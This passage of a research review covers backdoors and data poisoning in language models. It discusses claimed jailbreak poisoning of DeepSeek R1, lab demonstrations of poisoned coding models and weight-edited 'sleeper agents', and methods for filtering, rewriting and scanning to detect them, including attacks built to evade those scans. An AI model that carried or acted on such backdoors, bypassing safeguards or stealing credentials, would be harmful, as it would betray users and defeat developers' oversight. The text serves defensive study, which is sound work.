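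The amount of poison can't fully explain whether a planted preference survives post-training. Zhang and colleagues planted preferences using about a million tokens for each pair of products, and these survived post-training in models of up to 7 billion parameters. The 1.3B model here was trained on about 52 million tokens of poison for a single pair and retained almost none of the preference. The two studies used different post-training data, which may matter more than model size. For now, the claim that larger models are easier to poison holds at best for some payloads.

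### Claims about deployed models

The claim closest to a real safeguard bypass concerns DeepSeek's R1 model. Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator (2025) argue in *Poison in the Pipeline* that jailbreak instructions Pliny had published on GitHub ended up in R1's training data, and that mentioning them was then enough to make the model drop its restrictions, even without internet access.

They inferred this from how the model behaved. They report no confirmation from DeepSeek and no control test, such as the same request with an invented name in place of Pliny's, so we can't tell whether the published text made any difference. R1 may just have been easy to jailbreak. Even if the text did reach the training data, the model might only have learned who Pliny is and what sort of answers he is known for, and then produced answers like those. That would still be a security problem caused by public text,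 but it would be quite different from a hidden backdoor that an attacker designed.

In a similar case, Pliny got Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-Max to produce obscene song lyrics, and credited text he had spread online months before. The Stack's *AI agent whisperer liberates LLM to spout filthy Cardy B lyrics* quotes his account that the model found the text with its search tool. By that account, this was prompt injection, although some observers called it poisoning.

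More recent stories contain the same confusion. AdNews' *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (2026) describes a Reddit community with 46,000 followers, set up in January 2026 to discuss data poisoning and AI scrapers. Misinformation groups like this once got DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to say that Donald Trump had died of rabies. Wilkowski's *AI poisoning* (2026) reports that Google's AI Overviews were still describing an imaginary cat that wore a top hat and spoke Cantonese in February. Both products summarise search results, so a false web page can change their answers within days, without any training. These cases show that people can get false text into an AI system's input, but not that the text changed a model's weights.

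Some people are trying to poison real training data. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* reports on activists who want to corrupt the data that models learn from. They aim to make the models useless, which is closer to making them output gibberish than to stealing data or bypassing safeguards.

Carlini and colleagues looked for attacks by searching two image datasets for domains that had changed hands and now served different images. They found one such domain in the smaller dataset, but its new owner was only showing advertisements. They found none in LAION-400M. The test was sensible, but it covered only one method of attack, on images, up to 2022.

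### Malicious files and laboratory demonstrations

The security company JFrog found malicious code in 400 of more than a million models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, according to Trend Micro's *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI*. This code is ordinary malware packed into the model file, and it can attack a computer as soon as someone loads the model. *How to Backdoor Large Language Models* distinguishes this from bad behaviour embedded in the weights, and attributes the malware to insecure file formats that machine-learning researchers have long used. A safer format solves the malware problem but doesn't remove a backdoor the model has learned.

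In another incident unrelated to training, an attacker published two rigged versions of Microsoft's official toolkit for building AI agents on November 17, 2026. The toolkit has about 190,000 downloads a month. According to Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft's official Python agent framework* (2026), the added code collected passwords and access tokens from developers' computers and sent them to an outside address, while the toolkit kept working normally. The result is much like the credential theft in *SilentCall*, but the attacker needed no poisoned examples and didn't have to wait for anyone to train a model.

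Demonstrations of backdoors have become common, and news coverage can make them look like real attacks. In July 2026, Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer who also works for the security company Semgrep, fine-tuned an open model to write code that lets attackers run their own commands. Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* reports that the fine-tuning took ten poisoned examples, about an hour and less than $100, and that larger models were easier to poison.

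Ten examples is far fewer than credential theft took in *SilentCall*. But Paxton-Fear controlled the whole fine-tuning run, and anyone with that control can repeat the examples or raise the learning rate until the attack works. Digital Trends doesn't report the success rate or the amount of clean data, so we can't infer how well ten examples would work in a large company's dataset. *Pour moins de 100 dollars, un chercheur parvient à empoisonner un modèle* quotes two of Paxton-Fear's colleagues, who warn that people can predict almost nothing about a model's behaviour from its published weights.

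*The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* (Mada) describes fine-tuning backdoors into five open models of different designs, so that they inserted malicious code only when working on particular software projects. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) discusses how poisoned datasets and model checkpoints can turn coding agents against their users.

In another Microsoft demonstration, called Lazarus, researchers implanted a command backdoor without using any training data, by editing fewer than ten neurons in a finished model, according to Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026). The attacker must be able to change the stored weights, for instance through a compromised account. Microsoft hasn't seen anyone use the technique in an attack, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor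 technique for AI agents* (2026). In ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI 'sleeper agents'*, Kevin Kirkwood, head of security at the company Exabeam, agrees that the finding warrants preparation but thinks the talk of sleeper agents goes further than the evidence supports.

### Why the lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence

As of December 2026, no publicly confirmed case appears to exist in which text from the open web gave a deployed model a harmful backdoor. Such a case could have happened without being confirmed, because backdoors are hard to detect, as Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) points out. Odd behavior that a user notices could also come from a jailbreak, a prompt injection or a mistake by the model. Only the developer can search the training data for the cause, and outsiders usually can't even check whether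 a particular page was in it.

Banerjee, writing about AI sabotage, notes that victims don't like to admit that someone compromised their systems, and attackers gain nothing by publicizing an attack. Known cases may therefore be the less successful ones. Poison also takes around six months to show an effect after it is published, according to Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator, because developers retrain their models only at intervals.

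How much the silence tells us depends on the number of backdoors we have in mind. Suppose each successful one has an independent chance $d$ that somebody will discover it, trace it to the training data and make it public. The chance of hearing about none of $n$ backdoors is then

$$(1-d)^n.$$

If each backdoor had a 10% chance $d$ of being reported, a single one would stay unreported 90% of the time, but 20 would all stay unreported only about 12% of the time. The 10% is an illustration, since nobody knows the real figure. Still, the lack of reported cases is better evidence that such backdoors aren't widespread than that none exist.

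The lack of known cases is also stronger evidence about some attackers than others. Activists who want to embarrass AI companies would announce a success and publish the trigger, so their silence suggests they haven't managed it yet, though some of their groups may be too new for their text to have reached a finished model. A criminal or an intelligence service would keep a success secret. But criminals who want credentials can already get them by tampering with a software package, which works at once. That may explain the lack of cases more simply than any difficulty in poisoning a model.

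## Testing datasets and models for hidden backdoors

Developers don't have a reliable way to look for backdoors, which makes the lack of confirmed cases less reassuring than it would otherwise be. They can inspect the data before training or the model afterwards, and researchers published new methods for both in 2026. The methods for inspecting models work well on small models that researchers backdoored by fine-tuning, but the published tests don't include backdoors that formed during pretraining.

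### What ordinary tests can rule out

A backdoored model usually passes ordinary tests because those tests don't contain the trigger, and running more of them helps less than one might expect.

Suppose a tester gives a model $n$ randomly chosen prompts and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of this happening is $(1-p)^n$. The tester can be 95% confident that $p$ is below the value at which that chance drops to 5%:

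$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The approximation is good for large $n$, and the 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded. After 10,000 prompts without a failure, the failure rate is probably below 0.03%. At that rate, a service that answers 100 million requests a day could still fail 30,000 times daily.

A bigger problem is that the limit applies only to prompts like those in the test, so a correct test result can provide no information about an attack. Suppose the trigger appears by accident in one ordinary prompt in a billion. The backdoor then causes failures on at most one in a billion ordinary prompts, and a tester would need about three billion prompts for a 95% chance of including the trigger. But an attacker who knows the trigger can put it in every prompt and might succeed every time.

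Testers may find a backdoor without knowing its trigger, because the payload sometimes appears without it. Hu and colleagues saw this in at most 0.06% of answers to the tasks from their rare-string tests. At that rate, a tester would need about 5,000 answers for a 95% chance of seeing the payload once. At a high temperature, *SilentCall*'s agents stole credentials on 2% to 4% of ordinary requests, so 150 requests would usually be enough. The payload is easy to recognise if it is gibberish but hard if it is a subtle security flaw in otherwise normal code.

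### Filtering the training data

Suppose an attack needs $k$ poisoned documents in the training data, and the attacker gets $N$ of them as far as the developer's filters. To stop the attack, the filters must remove more than

$$1 - \frac{k}{N}$$

of the poisoned documents. If the attack needs 250 documents and 1,000 reach the filters, removing just over 75% is enough. If 25,000 reach them, the filters must remove more than 99%. This is why Hu and colleagues argue that filters need to catch nearly all the poison when a small amount is enough. Filters do much more against a payload that takes 500,000 documents, because even one that removes only half of the poison forces the attacker to get another 500,000 past the crawler.

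How well a filter works depends heavily on what the poisoned text looks like. Zhang and colleagues expect filters for toxic text to catch some of their safeguard-bypass documents, and filters for improbable text to catch some of the gibberish. They think the documents that teach prompt copying or false beliefs would get past most filters because they are in normal English. A page's source can matter too. OLMo's developers, for instance, didn't filter Wikipedia articles for toxicity. Hu and colleagues add that their prose documents contain no chat formatting for a filter to look for, and that those with ordinary file paths contain no strange strings either.

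A filter can be useful even if it removes many harmless documents by mistake. One that wrongly removed 0.1% of a 10-trillion-token dataset would discard about six million harmless documents of the length used in the gibberish experiments, with little effect on the developer. But anyone checking for an attack would have to find a few hundred poisoned documents mixed in with those six million. A filter can therefore protect a model without revealing that anyone tried to poison it.

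Searching the data for harmful outputs isn't enough either, because a model can learn a response that never appears in its training data. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz and colleagues chose a secret prompt and a secret response, both made of random tokens. They worked out how a model's weights would change if it trained on this pair, then searched for other text that would change the weights in nearly the same direction. If $g_s$ is the change from the secret pair and $g_p$ the change from a poisoned text, they looked for text with a high value of

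$$\cos(g_s, g_p) = \frac{g_s \cdot g_p}{\lVert g_s \rVert \, \lVert g_p \rVert},$$

which is 1 when the two changes point in exactly the same direction.

They put this text into the pretraining data of models with 135 million to 1.4 billion parameters, where it made up less than 0.005% of the tokens. The largest models trained on 10 billion tokens, so their data contained fewer than 500,000 poisoned tokens. Given the secret prompt, the models ranked tokens from the secret response among their 20 most likely next tokens far more often than expected by chance. For the 1.4B model, the probability of a result that strong without the poison was about $10^{-55}$.

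That figure is overwhelming evidence that the model had trained on the poison, which is what the researchers wanted to detect. It is weaker evidence of a usable backdoor, because a token counted as a success even if 19 others were more likely. Bouaziz and colleagues also didn't test whether the effect survives post-training. The poisoned text was close to nonsense, and a standard quality classifier rated every piece of it as low quality. A search for the payload would miss this poison, but a quality filter could remove it more easily than ordinary prose.

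### Rewriting the training data

Rewriting every document avoids having to identify the poisoned ones. In *Be Kind, Rewrite*, Halloran and Bhatt (2026) tested this on fine-tuning data. For each training example, their system finds similar examples in a trusted dataset and shows them to a language model, which rewrites the training example to make it harmless. They tried it against five backdoors that bypass safeguards, in four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

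Without a defence, the average attack success rate was 74.6%. Rewriting reduced it to 30.7%, or to 40.2% if the rewriting model didn't see the trusted examples. The best defence that didn't rewrite the data left it at 49.0%. Rewriting also added fairly little time. In one test, the whole process, from preparing the data to testing the model, took 6.5 minutes with rewriting and 4.7 minutes without it.

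Halloran and Bhatt also prove that trusted examples make a harmless rewrite more likely, but they don't establish how much more likely. The results varied a lot between models, with average attack success rates of 16.5% in Qwen 2.5 7B and 44.6% in Llama 3.1 8B. An attacker who fails can usually try again with another request, so the backdoor is still usable even at the lower rate.

The poison in these experiments was relatively easy to detect because it was meant to bypass safeguards, so it contained harmful requests and answers that a language model can recognise. A false technical detail would be harder to spot. Web pages may also be harder to clean than fine-tuning examples. When Graf and colleagues had a model paraphrase poisoned pages, the model removed most of the triggers but kept most of the harmful text.

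### Searching the finished model

Anyone who downloads a model without its training data has to look for backdoors in the model itself. In February 2026, Microsoft released a scanner that runs the suspect model and tries to reconstruct the trigger (*The Trigger in the Haystack*, 2026). Lelle tested two ways of checking adapters, one that runs them and one that only examines their weights (*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, 2026). Khilar recovered parts of triggers without running the suspect model (*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, 2026).

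The table gives their results. All the backdoors came from fine-tuning.

| Method | Models | Backdoors found | Clean models wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner | 270M–14B | 36 of 41 | 0 of 13 |
| Lelle, running the adapter | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | All if the test phrases resembled the trigger, otherwise 83–87% | None |
| Lelle, reading the weights | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | All | None |
| Khilar, reading the weights | SmolLM2 360M and GPT-2 medium | Part of the trigger named in 14 of 14 | 0 of 6 |

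The figures for Microsoft's scanner come from *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*. The scanner's success is notable because recovering triggers used to be very difficult. Khilar cites an earlier public competition in which trigger-search methods did about as well as guessing random sentences.

The false-alarm rates of zero are very uncertain because the samples were small. By the formula for tests without a failure, 0 of 13 is compatible with a true rate of up to 21%, and 0 of 6 with up to 39%. Even a low rate would matter to a site that hosts a million models. If one model in 1,000 had a backdoor, and a scanner found 88% of these but wrongly flagged 5% of clean models, fewer than 2% of the flagged models would have a backdoor.

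#### Microsoft's scanner

Microsoft's scanner relies on the fact that backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that taught them the backdoor. When the researchers prompted such models with the special markers that normally open a conversation, the models often reproduced pieces of those examples, including the trigger. The scanner collects this text, picks out suspicious phrases and tests each one. A real trigger tends to draw the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and make its output much less random. The scanner doesn't need to recover the exact trigger, because part of it, sometimes a single token, often activates the backdoor.

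The scanner works best when the payload is a fixed response. Microsoft says payloads that vary, such as insecure code written to fit each request, are harder to detect. The scanner also needs the model's weights, so outsiders can't scan a model they can reach only through a company's service.

A trigger that consists of a topic or attitude may be harder to recover. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's starting assumption on a model whose backdoor responded to users who seemed obsessed with a fictional series. The model generated 512 short texts without a prompt. Only one was related to the series, and it wouldn't have activated the backdoor. The test covered one model and only one step of the scanner, but a method that relies on the trigger appearing in generated text could take a long time to find such a backdoor.

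#### Lelle's adapter tests

Lelle's adapters sort prompts into attacks and harmless text, and the backdoor makes them label an attack as harmless. With 25 poisoned examples, 4.2% of the data, the backdoor worked every time and accuracy on normal prompts stayed at about 95%. Lelle then added many phrases to the start of test prompts and looked for any that changed the answers.

The choice of test phrases matters because a backdoor may respond unpredictably to phrases other than its exact trigger. One trigger cited a particular internet standard. The Qwen adapter also responded to citations of other documents in the same series 96% of the time, but to similar-looking citations from other organisations only 17% of the time. A Llama model trained on the same trigger responded instead to the common word at its start. Testers therefore can't cover all citations with a few examples, or assume that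 the unusual part of a phrase is what activates the backdoor.

A test that reads the weights avoids this guesswork, but it worked much less well on a larger model. At 1.5 billion parameters, it gave every poisoned adapter a higher score than every clean one. At 7 billion, a poisoned adapter scored higher than a clean one only 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The random starting point of training affected the weights more than the poison did. The test that runs the adapter still worked at 7 billion with the same threshold.

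#### Khilar's reading of the weights

Khilar compares a fine-tuned model with the model it started from. If $\Delta W$ is the change in a group of weights and $x_k$ is the model's internal representation of token $k$, the size of $\Delta W x_k$ shows how much fine-tuning changed the model's handling of that token. Some tokens score highly after any fine-tuning, so Khilar also takes the mean $\mu_k$ and standard deviation $s_k$ of the same measure across clean fine-tuned models and ranks tokens by

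$$z_k = \frac{\lVert \Delta W x_k \rVert - \mu_k}{s_k}.$$

In all 14 tests, the top-ranked word or word fragment belonged to the trigger. The ranking needs the comparison with clean models to work. Khilar tried it with and without the comparison on three backdoors, and it found the trigger in all three with the comparison and in none without it.

The tests were easy in some respects. Each model had fewer than 500 million parameters, an eighth of the training examples contained the trigger, and the trigger made the model agree with a user's wrong answer. Khilar also trained models to evade the method. The strongest attack hid the trigger from the method every time without weakening the backdoor, but Khilar tried this attack on only two triggers.

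#### Backdoors from pretraining

Khilar's method requires a clean starting model, so it is unsuitable for detecting poison from the web. If a backdoor formed during pretraining, the starting model has it too, and subtracting one model from the other removes most of the evidence. A developer would need a second model pretrained without the poison, but wouldn't know which documents to leave out. Lelle's weight test has the same limitation, because an adapter contains only the changes made in fine-tuning.

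Microsoft's scanner is a better candidate because it needs no clean model. But it depends on the model reproducing its poisoned examples, and a model may memorize a few hundred web pages among billions much less strongly than a fine-tuning set it trained on last. Prompting the model with the markers that open a conversation may also be a poor way to recover a web page that never contained them. Finding out how much these problems matter would require testing the scanner on a model with poisoned pretraining data.

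### Whether defenders have the advantage

Anthropic argues that poisoning favours defenders because they act after the attacker. Hu and colleagues would rather check an agent's actions than rely on clean data.

Moving second helps defenders only if they have a test that can find the poison. Attackers can read about published tests and design their poison to pass them, as Khilar's experiments show. But Khilar's attackers controlled the whole training run, while someone who posts web pages controls only the text of those pages. The developer can also keep running new tests on the data and the intermediate versions of the model for years, and the attacker can't revise a page that the developer has already saved. Anthropic's argument is therefore fairly strong for a developer worried about web pages, but weak for someone who downloads a model from a stranger, since the stranger could run every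 public test before uploading it.

Khilar cites proofs that an attacker who directly sets the weights of certain networks can hide a backdoor from any efficient inspection. These proofs don't cover attackers who can only supply training data. Kaneko's proof covers these attackers and is more encouraging, but it assumes the defender has labelled examples of the trigger.

Checking actions works even if the defender doesn't know the trigger, because a monitor only has to recognise that a command is dangerous. It also catches dangerous commands that come from prompt injection or an honest mistake. This makes Hu and colleagues' advice the better one for agents today. Checking actions helps less against a safeguard bypass, because the payload is an answer rather than a command. Developers can screen answers for harmful content, but judging meaning is harder than spotting a download from an unknown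 server. Monitoring also can't show that a model is free of backdoors, so developers still have a reason to inspect data and models.

### Harmless backdoors in real training runs

Developers could learn much more by planting harmless backdoors in their own large training runs, as Zhang and colleagues propose. Zhang and colleagues credit the idea to the technical report for Google's PaLM 2 model and to a 2024 survey of problems in AI safety.

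A developer might choose 50 triggers, each with a harmless payload such as a particular unusual sentence. It could plant ten of them with 50 documents each, ten with 250, and so on up to 25,000. Testing after every training stage would show how many documents form a backdoor at full scale, and which stage removes it. Ten triggers with 250 documents each would be about 4 million tokens, or 0.00004% of a 10-trillion-token dataset. Bordt and Pawelczyk's ten experiments in one training run didn't noticeably interfere with one another, which suggests that many triggers could share a run.

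Adding the documents before the filters would also let the developer measure how many get through. The finished model would contain backdoors learned in pretraining, with triggers the developer knows, so it could be used to run the missing test of Microsoft's scanner and similar methods.

Testing more triggers gives a more precise estimate of how often attacks succeed. If a developer tested ten backdoors, using 250 documents each, and all of them failed, it could say with 95% confidence only that such attacks succeed less than 26% of the time. The result would also apply only to documents written in the same way.

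*Gaperon* did part of this with two language-switching triggers, but it used 25,600 examples for each, so the result doesn't show how few examples would be enough. Commercial developers could run such tests on much larger models, but outsiders would learn nothing from them unless the developers published the results.

To imitate a safeguard bypass more closely, a developer could train the model to refuse questions about a harmless topic, such as otters, and plant documents in which a trigger switches that refusal off. For agents, the payload could be a command that only writes a line to a log. If these backdoors worked after full post-training with a few hundred documents each, developers would have good reason to expect harmful backdoors to work too.
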